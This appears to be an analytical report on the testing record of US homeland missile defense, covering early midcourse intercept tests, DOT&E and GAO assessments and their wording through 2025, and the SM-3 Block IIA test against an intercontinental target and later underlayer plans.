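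The kill vehicle would also have less time. The tests used a two-stage booster that reached about 2.2 kilometers per second, while the planned interceptor was to reach seven or eight. With the faster booster, the kill vehicle and the warhead could approach each other nearly twice as fast, which would almost halve the 94 seconds and double the sideways speed needed. The agency used the slower booster because the planned one did not fly until August 2001, 18 months behind schedule. Gronlund and colleagues accepted many of the other simplifications as normal for early tests, but could not see why the agency had not used a faster three-stage rocket like the one that launched the target.

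Geography and safety also limited the tests. Every target up to 2002 flew the same route, and the first five intercept attempts were planned for the same point, about 230 kilometers up, in the afternoon with the sun behind the kill vehicle. The low altitude kept debris from spreading in orbit, and Kadish noted that nobody wanted missile parts to fall on Californians or Hawaiians. The target also started near the early-warning radar and moved away from it. Boese (2001) pointed out in *Congress Releases Pentagon Report Criticizing Clinton NMD* that a real missile would start far away and come closer, so the radar would detect it later.

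### DOT&E's advice and Clinton's deferral

President Bill Clinton had planned to decide in 2000 whether to start building the system, aiming to have it ready in 2005. A 1999 law made it national policy to deploy an effective defense as soon as technologically possible. Clinton said he would weigh the threat, the technology, the cost and the effect on national security, including arms control. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union banned a defense of the whole country, and Russia refused to change it.

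The Pentagon scheduled its own review to follow only three intercept attempts, first setting it for June 2000 and later moving it to August. DOT&E's director, Philip Coyle, objected to the date in his annual report, excerpted in the Arms Control Association's *The Coyle Report* (2000). He called the review an "artificial decision point" and warned that programs driven by schedule instead of results had nearly always suffered. Kadish denied that the program was under undue pressure.

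Coyle's full assessment followed in August 2000. According to excerpts in the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology* (2001), the Pentagon's criteria required two intercepts, at least one with all parts of the system working together. The program had made one intercept in three attempts, and that one had mainly tested the kill vehicle. A simulation meant to show whether the system could defend all 50 states was not ready. Test schedules were slipping by 20 months every three years, while the construction and production schedules had not moved.

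Coyle concluded that the results supported further development but not deployment, and made 50 recommendations. GAO later sorted them into 20 on flight testing, 13 on ground testing, 12 on discrimination and five on management. Coyle wanted the agency to:

- stop using the large balloon, which did not resemble the warhead at all;
- fly tumbling warheads, balloons that were not spherical, and decoys that imitated the warhead;
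- give the radar a "pop quiz" on objects it had not seen described in detail;
- launch several interceptors at several targets at once;
- phase out the beacon and raise the speed of the encounters.

A tumbling warhead may be the easiest countermeasure. At the House hearing, Coyle explained that an attacker need only not spin the warhead to steady it. Tumbling makes the missile less accurate, but it also makes the warhead's signal fluctuate, which can make the warhead much harder to hit.

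Welch's panel, then called the National Missile Defense Independent Review Team (2000), had reached a more favorable view in June 2000. It found that the technical capability existed to develop and field a limited system against the simplest threat. It saw no technical reason to change the 2005 date, although it rated the schedule high-risk. But the panel was judging whether engineers could build such a system, while Coyle was asking whether tests had shown that it worked. The panel also reported before the third attempt failed. Both Coyle and the panel wanted a wider range of test conditions and more work on countermeasures.

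Kadish described the program as a "glass half-full". In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Lieutenant General Ronald T. Kadish, USAF* (Kadish, 2000), he reported that about 93 percent of critical engagement functions had been demonstrated, one percentage point short of the plan. Many of those functions had worked in tests that missed the target. Kadish also noted that famous programs had failed often at first. The Atlas missile had 12 failures in two and a half years of flight tests, and the first US spy satellite program had 12 failures and mishaps before it succeeded. Coyle agreed that failures were to be expected, but drew the opposite conclusion about the schedule. The Polaris and Minuteman missile programs had each flown more than 100 tests, and he thought a program with so few tests could not absorb its setbacks.

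On September 1, 2000, Clinton left the decision to the next president. He said he did not have "enough confidence in the technology and the operational effectiveness of the entire NMD system" (national missile defense). He also wanted more time for diplomacy with Russia and US allies, so Coyle's advice was not his only reason for waiting. The Pentagon kept Coyle's assessment from Congress for more than eight months, and the public first saw it in June 2001.

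### Bush's order and the promise of a modest defense

In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reorganized the program under the new Missile Defense Agency. The agency would no longer have to meet formal requirements written by the armed services. It would field whatever worked, in two-year blocks, and improve it later. Officials called this a "capability-based" approach, and it removed the standard Coyle had used to judge the system. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that June.

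By the time of Bush's order in December, the program had four more hits and one more miss. Rumsfeld said the next day that the first system would be "a very preliminary, modest capability". This was an honest description, but the tests were not enough to calculate how reliable the system would be. Even if the eight attempts had been independent trials under identical conditions, five hits would be consistent with a true success rate from about 24 to 91 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). That range would apply only to slow encounters that involved a balloon and a beacon.

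### What the agency planned to field, and what it had flown

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), published that February, compared the planned system with its test record and found that none of the components due by September had flown in the form the military would use.

| Component | Planned for September 2004 | Test record and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | Up to 10, with new three-stage boosters, in Alaska and California | Every intercept attempt had used the slower two-stage booster, launched from Kwajalein |
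| Cobra Dane radar, Alaska | Would track missiles in real time | Had only collected data on Russian missile tests; no part in intercept tests planned through September 2007 |
| Early-warning radar, California | Upgraded to track the target cluster | Beacon or GPS data had aimed the interceptor instead |
| Battle-management software | First operational version | Not yet used in an intercept attempt |
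| Whole system | On duty against long-range missiles | No full demonstration planned before that date |

GAO concluded that the agency could not yet credibly assess how effective the whole system would be. Predictions were based on analysis and simulation of the separate parts, with limited flight data to support them.

Discrimination was a particular problem because neither Cobra Dane nor the California radar could do more than sort objects roughly. They could dismiss debris, but they would class a good decoy as a threat, along with the part of the missile that released it. Only an X-band radar could do better, and the agency did not expect to have one at sea until late 2005. Until then, the kill vehicle would have to make the final choice of target on its own. The prime contractor rated the vehicle's ability to do this as meeting expectations, again based on analysis and simulation. Coyle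 had recommended testing the kill vehicle on the ground against realistic scenes of warheads and decoys, in a chamber that imitated space. The agency had begun work on such a facility in Tennessee, then put off the tests because it needed the money for other things.

The agency had done more about Coyle's recommendations on flight tests. It was building new launch sites and adding five areas for attempting intercepts, and it planned to stop using the beacon to guide the defense. DOT&E's new director viewed these changes favorably. But only one of the five areas was due for use before September 2004, and the agency had cut the number of flight tests planned through fiscal 2005 from 19 to 12. Eight of the 12 had already taken place, largely under the conditions Coyle had criticized.

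The agency also dropped the operational test in the earlier plan. The law required such a test before full-rate production, but the agency was fielding a few interceptors without making a production decision. Instead, it planned to combine some operational goals with its developmental tests.

The Pentagon replied to GAO that its test program had changed since Coyle made his recommendations. It also said GAO had overlooked the strength of a future layered defense, which would attack missiles at different stages of flight. GAO answered that the technical problems remained and that nobody had yet demonstrated the value of the layers. The Pentagon agreed that DOT&E should report on the unfinished recommendations, but thought existing reports were enough.

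### The promise of harder targets

The agency told GAO that its targets would become more complex and challenging as the system's ability to pick out the warhead was "incrementally proven". Officials had made similar promises before. In a 2000 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that further flight tests would increasingly challenge this ability. Kadish told Congress that the tests would become progressively more stressful.

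The agency did some of this. It added two small balloons in 2002, spent much more on discrimination research, and planned four flights through fiscal 2006 to test its radars, with the kind of "pop quiz" elements Coyle had wanted. Kadish had pointed out in 2000 that the program had flown a wide range of countermeasures, including jammers, past its radars. Coyle welcomed those flights, but they did not test whether a kill vehicle could choose and hit the right object.

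The intercept tests fell well short of the promise. In August 2000 the program expected that, from IFT-9 onward, it would fly balloons that matched parts of the warhead's signature. But IFT-9, in October 2002, carried the same balloons as the test before. Wright estimates from earlier data that the large balloon was still several times brighter than the warhead and the small ones were considerably dimmer. Early plans also called for tumbling warheads in 2001 and 2002, but none had flown in an intercept test by the end of 2018.

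GAO then examined the test plan, which ran through September 2007, three years after the system was due to enter service. The plan included no intercept test against the countermeasures that DOT&E had said would be simple for an enemy to build. Officials said they were analyzing the problem and might add such tests later. They had also scheduled no "pop quiz" for the kill vehicle, even though it would have to make the final choice of target.

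The promise had no date, and it depended on a condition that the easy tests could not satisfy. Tests showing that a kill vehicle can tell a warhead from a much brighter balloon do not establish that it can tell a warhead from a close copy. If the agency waited for proof before flying harder decoys, it could wait indefinitely. The system would go on duty whether or not the harder tests took place, so delaying them did not reduce the program's authorized use.

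In February 2004, GAO expected two more intercept tests before the September deadline, the first with the new boosters. Neither took place in time. The next attempt came on December 15, two years after the previous one, and failed before the kill vehicle could reach its target.

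## How the official rating of homeland missile defense changed after 2004

DOT&E assesses for Congress each year what Ground-based Midcourse Defense can do. For fiscal 2004, the year the system went on duty, DOT&E wrote that it "should have some limited capability" against a missile from North Korea. By March 2026, DOT&E was reporting that the system had "demonstrated the capability" to defend the United States from a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

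The table shows the wording used in between. Entries up to 2012 rely mostly on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Lather, Rinse, Repeat* (2013), an advocacy group's collection of quotations. Later entries rely on DOT&E's own reports.

| Fiscal year | DOT&E's judgment | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | "Should have some limited capability" against a North Korean missile | Five hits in eight attempts, all with a slower booster |
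| 2005 | "May have some inherent defensive capability" against a limited attack | Miss in December 2004 |
| 2006 | Needs more flight data under stressing conditions | Hit in September 2006 |
| 2007–2009 | Has demonstrated a limited capability against a simple threat | Hits in September 2007 and December 2008 |
| 2010–2011 | Same, but elsewhere only that test results "suggest" a capability | Two misses in 2010, and ground tests |
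| 2012 | Capability "has not increased" | No flight test |
| 2013–2014 | Has demonstrated a "partial capability" against small numbers of simple missiles | Miss in July 2013, hit in June 2014 |
| 2016 | Has demonstrated a "limited capability" against the same threats | A flight in January 2016 with no intercept attempt |
| 2017 | Has "demonstrated capability" against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all sensors take part | First hit on a target of intercontinental range, May 2017 |
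| 2018–2020 | Same | Two-interceptor test, March 2019 |
| 2024–2025 | Same | Hit in December 2023 |

The wording did not follow the test results. In 2007, DOT&E first wrote that the system had "demonstrated" a limited capability, and warned that there had been too few flight tests for much statistical confidence. It kept that wording after both tests in 2010 failed.

DOT&E was more careful in another chapter of the fiscal 2010 report. It wrote only that the results of a ground test that August "suggested" a capability against limited, uncomplicated long-range attacks. In that test, an Army crew ran the system against simulated missiles. The test also showed that some parts of the United States were harder to defend than others.

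### The intercept record

From 2006 on, the Missile Defense Agency tested the kind of interceptor it had put in its silos in Alaska and California. The interceptor's kill vehicle has come in three versions, called CE-I, CE-II and CE-II Block I (CE stands for "capability enhancement").

| Test | Date | Interceptor | Target's range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTG-02 | September 1, 2006 | CE-I | Intermediate | Hit, but not hard enough to count as a kill |
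| FTG-03a | September 28, 2007 | CE-I | Intermediate | Hit |
| FTG-05 | December 5, 2008 | CE-I | Intermediate | Hit |
| FTG-06 | January 31, 2010 | CE-II | Intermediate | Miss: a steering thruster failed |
| FTG-06a | December 15, 2010 | CE-II | Intermediate | Miss: vibration upset the guidance unit |
| FTG-07 | July 5, 2013 | CE-I | Intermediate | Miss: the kill vehicle did not separate |
| FTG-06b | June 22, 2014 | CE-II | Intermediate | Hit |
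| FTG-15 | May 2017 | CE-II Block I | Intercontinental | Hit |
| FTG-11 | March 2019 | CE-II Block I, then CE-II | Intercontinental | Hit; the second interceptor struck another object |
| FTG-12 | December 2023 | New booster with two or three stages | Intermediate | Hit |

GAO counted five hits in eight attempts from 2007 to 2019, or 63 percent. It left out the 2006 flight because the Missile Defense Agency had planned it only to collect data, and because DOT&E had reported that the hit would not have destroyed the warhead. DOT&E's table of intercept tests still lists that flight as a hit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis* gave a success rate of 40 percent for the ten most recent tests through 2018, but those ten begin with the miss of December 2004.

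By GAO's method of counting, the interceptors have hit their targets in six of nine tests, including the one in December 2023. That result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 30 to 93 percent if the tests were identical trials, but they differed, and the kill vehicle versions have different records. By 2019 the CE-I had hit in two of three attempts, the CE-II in one of three and the Block I in two of two. Only eight of the 44 interceptors in the fleet that year carried the Block I.

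### Faults in interceptors already on duty

The three misses exposed different faults. In the January 2010 test, one of the kill vehicle's thrusters failed in flight after a worker had installed a part improperly, and the main radar also malfunctioned. In December 2010, vibration from the thrusters disrupted the unit that measures the kill vehicle's motion. In July 2013, a battery leaked electrolyte, the voltage shifted, and the flight computer shut down before the kill vehicle could separate from its booster.

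The January 2010 fault was a manufacturing error that might have affected one interceptor or several. The vibration problem was a design flaw, and the agency had put CE-II interceptors in silos before it flew one in an intercept test. GAO reported that correcting those interceptors added $186 million to the program's cost. After the 2013 miss, the agency wrote software that lets the computer reset itself and installed it on every CE-I on duty. It planned to put redesigned batteries and grounding only into new interceptors.

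These repairs left a fleet with several hardware configurations, and test results for one did not fully apply to another. The interceptor that succeeded in the June 2014 test had more carefully screened batteries and a new mounting for its guidance unit, which the interceptors on duty lacked. As late as fiscal 2016, DOT&E rated the interceptors' reliability and availability as low and noted that testing was still revealing new ways for them to fail.

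DOT&E particularly wanted another test of the CE-I, the oldest version of the kill vehicle. The CE-I had hit targets in relatively short, slow engagements but had failed in its only attempt at a harder one. The agency planned to include a CE-I in the two-interceptor test, then scheduled for fiscal 2017. When that test took place in March 2019, both interceptors carried newer kill vehicles, although 20 of the 44 interceptors on duty still carried CE-Is.

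The fleet kept growing despite the misses. In March 2013, the Secretary of Defense set a goal of adding interceptors by December 2017, and the agency met it, according to GAO. When he set the goal, the system had not hit a target for more than four years, and DOT&E's latest judgment was that the system's capability had not increased.

The agency at first proposed to start producing the next interceptor after a single flight test with no intercept. After talking to DOT&E's staff, it changed the plan to require two successful intercept tests. It had not set such a condition for any of the three earlier versions.

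### The dispute over "demonstrated"

DOT&E's fiscal 2013 report, published in January 2014, credited the system with a demonstrated "partial capability" against small numbers of simple intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles from North Korea or Iran. The system had last hit a target in December 2008.

Mostly Missile Defense's *The FY 2013 DOT&E Report and the GMD System*, a blog post from that month, objected to the word "demonstrated". It argued that in missile defense the word normally means that a successful intercept test has shown the capability, and that DOT&E used it that way elsewhere in the same chapter. But the agency had never flight-tested the system against a target of intercontinental range, or against more than one target at a time. The post also noted that in 2011 DOT&E had written only that ground tests "suggest" a limited capability, and that the next line of the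 2013 chapter ruled out any improvement because of that year's flight tests.

DOT&E had also used "demonstrated" every year from 2007 to 2011, so the comparison with 2011 is a little unfair. But those earlier sentences referred to "a simple threat". The 2013 sentence extended the claim to intercontinental missiles and to several missiles at once, and no flight test had shown either.

The best argument for the wording is that the agency's targets carried realistic warheads. According to DOT&E's *2014 Assessment of the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* (2015), every target from 2006 to 2014 had an intermediate-range booster but released a mock warhead like that of an intercontinental missile. A realistic warhead matters more than a realistic booster because the kill vehicle reaches the warhead long after the booster has burned out. The argument is weaker on speed, since a warhead on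 a 10,000 km flight travels nearly a fifth faster than one at the top of the intermediate range, and DOT&E classed the closing speeds in all seven tests as low or medium. Using realistic warheads also doesn't show how the system would handle several missiles.

DOT&E also used a six-level scale for how much testing had demonstrated:

| Level | What the testing has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | A concept, supported by analysis and laboratory work |
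| 2 | Specific capabilities, in flights of developmental or older equipment |
| 3 | Specific, limited capabilities, in flights with key operational parts but mainly developmental aims |
| 4 | Specific, limited capabilities, in realistic intercept tests with all the operational parts |
| 5 | Broad but incomplete capabilities, with independently accredited models |
| 6 | The full set of required capabilities |

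DOT&E's assessment put the homeland system at Level 3 against both intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. "Partial" is a fair description of that level, and a system can have "demonstrated" something on this scale without being ready for war. But DOT&E's explanation of the scale calls Level 3 "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists". Those words appear only in the body of the assessment. The summary gives the scale and the rating, so a member of Congress who read no further would have had to work out from the tables that testing had not yet established a useful defense.

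The same assessment graded flight tests since fiscal 2010 against nine criteria for realism. None of the four tests of the homeland system met more than five criteria, and the agency did not use a threat-representative target in any of them. All four tests of THAAD, which defends against shorter-range missiles, met eight. No system had faced complex countermeasures.

Officials' public statements that year differed slightly from the written rating. Gilmore (2015), DOT&E's director, told a Senate subcommittee in March that the agency had demonstrated the system's capability against small numbers of simple missiles. He omitted the word "partial," which appeared in his office's assessment the same month, and described the interceptors' reliability as "less than desired," while the assessment called it low. He also told the senators that his missile defense assessments were often partly subjective,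 especially for this system.

On July 17, 2013, 12 days after the CE-I miss, the agency's director, Vice Admiral James Syring, told senators that a successful flight in January, with no intercept attempt, gave "confidence and cautious optimism" that the agency had fixed the CE-II's vibration problem. DOT&E's report for that year was less positive, describing the January flight as "mostly as expected" and mentioning several unexpected results that the agency was still analyzing. The rating did not improve. In June 2014, however, the repaired CE-II hit its target, which supported Syring's claim.

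### The upgrade of 2017

By fiscal 2016, DOT&E had gone back to writing "limited" instead of "partial". It described its assessment as unchanged, so the two words apparently meant the same thing.

In May 2017 the system hit a target of intercontinental range for the first time. The test was also the first intercept by a Block I kill vehicle and the first flight of a new three-stage booster, and DOT&E found no fault in the system's performance. This result removed one of the objections from 2014. DOT&E's next report, *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)*, upgraded the rating. It dropped "limited" and replaced "simple" missiles with missiles that carry "simple countermeasures". It also made the rating conditional on the defense having its full network of sensors and command systems. The condition matters because a year earlier DOT&E had reported that radars were not available often enough,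 though it kept the details classified.

One intercept is weak evidence for the new wording. DOT&E classed the May 2017 flight as a developmental test, but its 2015 definitions required a test with mainly operational aims to move the system above Level 3. It is even harder to find an intercept that supports the reference to countermeasures. Wright found that no intercept test through 2018 had included realistic decoys. In January 2016 the agency flew a kill vehicle past a more complex scene with countermeasures, but it did not try to hit anything, and Gilmore had said that even planning that flight revealed problems with discrimination. DOT&E may have meant simpler countermeasures than Wright did, in which case both statements are true, but its public report did not define "simple".

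News coverage of the rating tended to omit some of its conditions. CSIS's *DoD Report*, a short notice from a Washington research institute, announced that defense against intercontinental missiles had "improved" and mentioned simple countermeasures, but not the need for a full set of sensors. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Says Its $180 Billion Missile Defense System Has Improved* included the sensors but left the countermeasures out of its sentence on the rating. In the report that upgraded the rating, DOT&E repeated that it could not quantify the system's effectiveness.

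The March 2019 test was better evidence than the one that had prompted the upgrade. DOT&E called it the system's first operational flight test, though the system had been on duty for more than 14 years. The defenders fired two interceptors at one intercontinental-range target with countermeasures, much as they would in a real attack. The first interceptor destroyed the mock warhead, and the second hit one of the remaining objects, as designed. Later analysis found some unexpected results. GAO said they did not affect the outcome, DOT&E recommended a closer look at them, and the rating stayed the same.

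GAO reported in 2020 that the Missile Defense Agency still needed to test an intercept at night and a defense against several missiles at once. The next intercept test, in December 2023, instead used an intermediate-range target and an interceptor that can fly with either two or three stages, which gives the defense more choice about where to intercept a missile. DOT&E again left the rating unchanged, including the words "a small number".

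### Why DOT&E gives no percentage

Ten flight tests cover too few of the possible attacks for DOT&E to estimate the system's chance of stopping one. It also needs simulations of many more attacks, and an independent test agency can accredit the simulation models only with enough flight data. A shortage of that data therefore delays both the accreditation and the estimate.

The misses made the shortage worse, since a kill vehicle that fails early collects little data about the warhead. DOT&E could not use some of the data from the successful June 2014 test for the interceptors on duty, because their parts were different. According to GAO, the program has averaged less than one flight test a year, although its early plans called for up to four. Gilmore partly defended the slow pace, telling the senators that engineers need time to study one test before they plan the next, and that going much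 faster would take more skilled staff and more test facilities.

The date for a full evaluation kept moving. In 2010 the agency expected it to take at least six more years. In 2015 Gilmore thought the data would probably not be good enough until the early 2020s. In 2017 DOT&E wrote that accreditation across the whole missile defense system was still "several years away".

In fiscal 2019 the independent testers accredited several models of the homeland system for the first time. But in fiscal 2020 DOT&E still found the models insufficient for a quantitative assessment, and said they lagged behind current threats in countermeasures, debris, raid sizes and electronic attack. It also reported that the yearly flight tests Congress had required were not feasible because the Missile Defense Agency had too few interceptors.

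By fiscal 2024 the independent testers had accredited more than 90 percent of the models of US weapons and sensors for ground tests, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. They had not accredited the newer models of enemy missiles or the models of the debris left after an intercept. DOT&E judged the simulations of the missile defense system as a whole "not adequate" for operational assessments.

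That year the agency also stopped funding the End-to-End Digital Integrated System-Level Simulation, a detailed model of all the missile defenses working together. It had been developing the model to complement ground tests that run in real time and have difficulty representing complicated attacks. The agency did not restore the funding in fiscal 2025. DOT&E wrote in both years that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

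### The rejected test plan

In December 2024 DOT&E disapproved version 26.1 of the agency's master test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. The office had approved the previous version only that September. A major reason was that two ships that support flight tests, the *Pacific Collector* and the *Pacific Tracker*, were near the end of their service lives. Both had to be replaced or kept in service longer, and both needed new radars, before the agency could test its next interceptor.

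The rejection had some effect. In fiscal 2025 the agency received full funding to replace one ship and partial funding for a second ship and its radar. It expects the ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. It also began reworking its test program to allow more frequent flight tests, and DOT&E planned to review the changes during fiscal 2026. The dispute did not affect the interceptors on duty.

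DOT&E's fiscal 2025 chapter, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, reported that tests and simulations across the missile defenses still included too little variety in countermeasures, electronic attack, debris, raid sizes and engagements involving several weapons. The Missile Defense Agency often designed flight tests to demonstrate one new capability instead of recreating a realistic attack. DOT&E had also been reporting since fiscal 2021 that adversaries were developing missiles faster than the agency could develop targets and models to represent them.

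The homeland system gained a new radar in Alaska, built to tell warheads from other objects. In June 2025 the radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed the data to the system, which simulated an intercept. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, recommended that the Missile Defense Agency fund the system-level simulation, build targets and threat models faster, and get its models independently accredited for countermeasures and realistic raids.

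## A regional interceptor tried once against an intercontinental missile

On November 16, 2020, a US Navy destroyer shot down a target representing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. It used the SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor that the United States and Japan had developed to stop shorter-range missiles. GAO describes it as a defense against medium- and intermediate-range missiles. Navy ships and a few sites on land fire SM-3s as part of Aegis, a combat system that links radars, computers and missiles. Like the silo-based interceptors in Alaska and California, the Block IIA carries a kill vehicle. The Missile Defense Agency hoped to use the Block IIA as a second line of defense for the United States itself.

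### What an intercontinental target changes

A warhead on a least-energy flight of 4,000 km comes down at about 5.4 km/s, and one on a 10,000 km flight at about 7.2 km/s. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy plans FY2026 purchase of 12 SM-3 Block IIA* gives the interceptor's speed as more than Mach 10, or roughly 3.4 km/s. At those speeds, the interceptor and warhead would approach each other head-on at 10.6 km/s for the longer flight, instead of 8.8 km/s for the shorter one. The kill vehicle would have about a sixth less time to correct its course.

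A faster warhead also gives the ship less time. Suppose the ship's radar detects the warhead 1,000 km away and the crew needs 40 seconds to track it and fire. The slower warhead covers that distance in 185 seconds, which leaves 145 seconds for the interceptor's flight. The faster warhead leaves only 99 seconds. An interceptor averaging 3 km/s could travel about 435 km against the slower warhead, but only about 300 km against the faster one. The area a ship can defend grows roughly with the square of that distance, so it would shrink by about half.

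The Navy can get around the limits of the ship's own radar with an "engage-on-remote" shot, in which distant radars and satellites track the missile and send the data through a command network called C2BMC. The ship uses that data to launch and guide its interceptor, so it can fire long before its own radar can detect the warhead. But this requires sensors in the right places and a working network, and the kill vehicle must correct for any error in the remote tracking data.

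### The case for a second layer

Congress ordered the test in its fiscal 2018 defense bill, passed in the year North Korea first flew an intercontinental missile. Congress wanted to know by the end of 2020 whether the Block IIA could defeat such a missile. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, said the Pentagon was looking at more sensors and weapons to back up the silo-based system and "hedge against unexpected developments in the missile threat". The agency proposed an "underlay" of Block IIAs and THAAD to cover possible gaps, according to Defense News' *Congressional watchdog concerned over using US Navy interceptor for homeland missile defense* (2021).

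A second layer could stop warheads that the first one misses. If the silo-based system stopped half of the warheads and the second layer stopped half of the rest, only a quarter would get through, provided the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. But the Block IIA and the silo-based interceptors both use infrared to find the warhead above the atmosphere, so a decoy that fooled one might well fool the other. Both can also depend on the same command network. THAAD can also intercept inside the atmosphere, where air slows light decoys, but GAO lists it as a defense against missiles of no more than "limited intermediate-range".

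The layers also have to coordinate so that they don't waste interceptors on the same warhead or each leave it to another. *Aegis BMD*, a fiscal 2020 chapter by the testing office DOT&E, reported that Aegis had practiced only "rudimentary engagement coordination" with THAAD. A flight test of both with Patriot, a shorter-range defense, had been delayed to fiscal 2028.

### The shot northeast of Hawaii

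The Missile Defense Agency had planned the test, FTM-44, for May 2020, but the pandemic delayed it. At about 7:50 p.m. Hawaii time on November 16, the target took off from Kwajalein Atoll and flew toward the open ocean northeast of Hawaii. The destroyer USS *John Finn*, simulating a defense of Hawaii, received tracking data through C2BMC, launched an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor and destroyed the target. The Missile Defense Agency's *U.S. conducts successful SM-3 Block IIA intercept test against ICBM target* (2020) called the target "threat-representative" and said the test had met its main objective.

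*MDA Admiral* (Burgess, 2020) reports that Hill gave more detail at a naval engineering conference three days later. The ship had not used its own sensors for targeting. Few sensors covered the target's path, so errors in its predicted position built up. The kill vehicle had to deal with "a lot of error" when it began to look for the warhead, and it corrected its course with four small rockets that fire sideways. A video link from the interceptor and a sensor in space confirmed the hit.

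In this respect FTM-44 was harder than the early tests of the silo-based system, in which the defense aimed with the help of position data from the target itself. FTM-44 showed that a Block IIA could recover from a poor track and that a ship could fire using data from elsewhere.

The geometry was easier in other ways. The ship waited northeast of Hawaii, where the target was headed, so its interceptor probably did not have to fly far to one side. The target also came from the west-southwest, while a missile from North Korea would approach from the northwest, past a different set of sensors.

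The target's speed is also unclear. Honolulu is about 3,900 km from Kwajalein and about 7,400 km from Pyongyang. On a least-energy path, a missile from North Korea would reach Hawaii at about 6.7 km/s, and one from Kwajalein would be slower. A powerful enough booster can make up the difference by flying a steeper or flatter path, and the agency may have done this. Its announcement gave neither the target's speed nor its range.

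### Two descriptions of the same test

GAO's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, an appendix to its April 2021 report on the agency, describes the test quite differently from the announcement. It calls the target "simple" and the conditions "highly favorable", and notes that this was not an operational test. GAO concluded that the Block IIA needed more development before it could support a layered defense of the homeland.

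The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to GAO, the Missile Defense Agency itself described the target as a simple intercontinental missile, and DOT&E's *Missile Defense System*, the testing office's fiscal 2021 chapter, also uses the word "simple". The agency's announcement had already called FTM-44 a developmental test, and Hill had described it as "a step in the process" of deciding whether a layered defense was feasible. A simple target can also be threat-representative if an enemy's missile is simple. But the announcement did not mention that the target was simple, and a reader could easily have taken "threat-representative" to include missiles with decoys.

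GAO's description of the conditions as "highly favorable" is harder to reconcile with Hill's account of sparse sensors and a drifting track. GAO's appendix does not list those conditions. GAO may have meant the ship's position or the lack of complications in the target, neither of which Hill addressed.

One hit in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The single hit was enough to answer Congress's question about feasibility, but not to show how often the interceptor would succeed, even against another simple target.

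### The interceptor's other record

From February 2017 to December 2018, the agency tried five times to intercept medium- and intermediate-range targets with the Block IIA and succeeded three times. Engineers detected a thruster anomaly in one flight test. While they investigated and fixed it, the program delivered only five of the 11 Block IIAs planned for fiscal 2020, according to GAO. The first two went to FTM-44, one of them as a spare.

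That year the agency also deleted a major operational flight test from its plan, so the Block IIA entered initial production after only one such test. Simulations were supposed to supply more of the evidence, but the agency found an error in one of the models and had to rerun them. DOT&E added that it could not confidently assess the missile's reliability until it had more data from ground tests that imitate flight.

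The interceptor did better later. In February 2024 it hit a medium-range target with countermeasures, in what DOT&E called Aegis's most stressing engagement of that kind. By then the missile was meeting its reliability requirement, though the agency had fired too few to establish this with statistical confidence. When the Pentagon approved full production, it required periodic flight tests for as long as the missile is in service. This requirement is useful because it provides evidence after approval, but the tests will not show how the interceptor performs against intercontinental missiles if the targets stay within medium range.

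According to GAO, the agency's documents showed that it planned to develop and buy an upgraded version of the Block IIA for the homeland mission rather than rely on the existing one. The 2020 hit would therefore be evidence for the upgraded version only as far as the two designs matched.

GAO was also cautious because the Pentagon's previous attempt at an interceptor for intercontinental missiles, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, had reused some Block IIA parts. The Pentagon cancelled it after large overruns and doubts about its design, and the reused parts were linked to some of its performance problems. Those parts may still work well in the Block IIA, and the hit in 2020 is some evidence that they do. But GAO warned that the new role could add considerable uncertainty about cost, schedule and performance to a program that had only just entered production.

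### Guam, Golden Dome and the homeland

The underlayer has since returned in two forms. One is for the US territory of Guam. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the agency asked for money to begin developing an underlayer there, with a network upgrade for the Block IIA and a transportable launcher, according to Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency's FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025). Guam is about 3,400 km from North Korea, so a North Korean missile aimed at it would need only intermediate range, which the Block IIA was built to counter. In December 2024 the agency used a new radar and a Block IIA fired from Guam to intercept a medium-range target. Such tests are much more relevant to defending Guam than to defending Hawaii or the mainland.

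The other form is part of the Golden Dome missile shield. In July 2025 the Missile Defense Agency asked companies for ideas for mobile launchers that they could field within two years as part of a domestic underlayer (Sherman, 2025, *MDA seeks next-generation domestic missile launcher for 'Golden Dome' underlayer*). A formal solicitation followed on August 14 (Everstine, *MDA Outlines Golden Dome Underlayer Interceptor Goals*). Fielding a launcher on time would not show which missiles its interceptors can stop.

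Public budget documents also leave the Block IIA's role in Golden Dome unclear. Congress gave the Pentagon $800 million to speed up "next-generation intercontinental ballistic missile defense systems". The *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, allocates $367 million of this to demonstrations of hypersonic weapons. The description of the other $433 million is classified.

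The Pentagon planned to buy 12 Block IIA interceptors in fiscal 2026 and requested 136 for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon More Than Doubles Funding For Missile Defense Interceptors In 2027 Request*. The increase may reflect concern about stocks for forces around the world, which industry sources expressed to Army Recognition, rather than a role in homeland defense. Most of the Missile Defense Agency's procurement money for fiscal 2027 depended on a separate spending bill. In August 2026, the head of Golden Dome warned that the whole effort would probably end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

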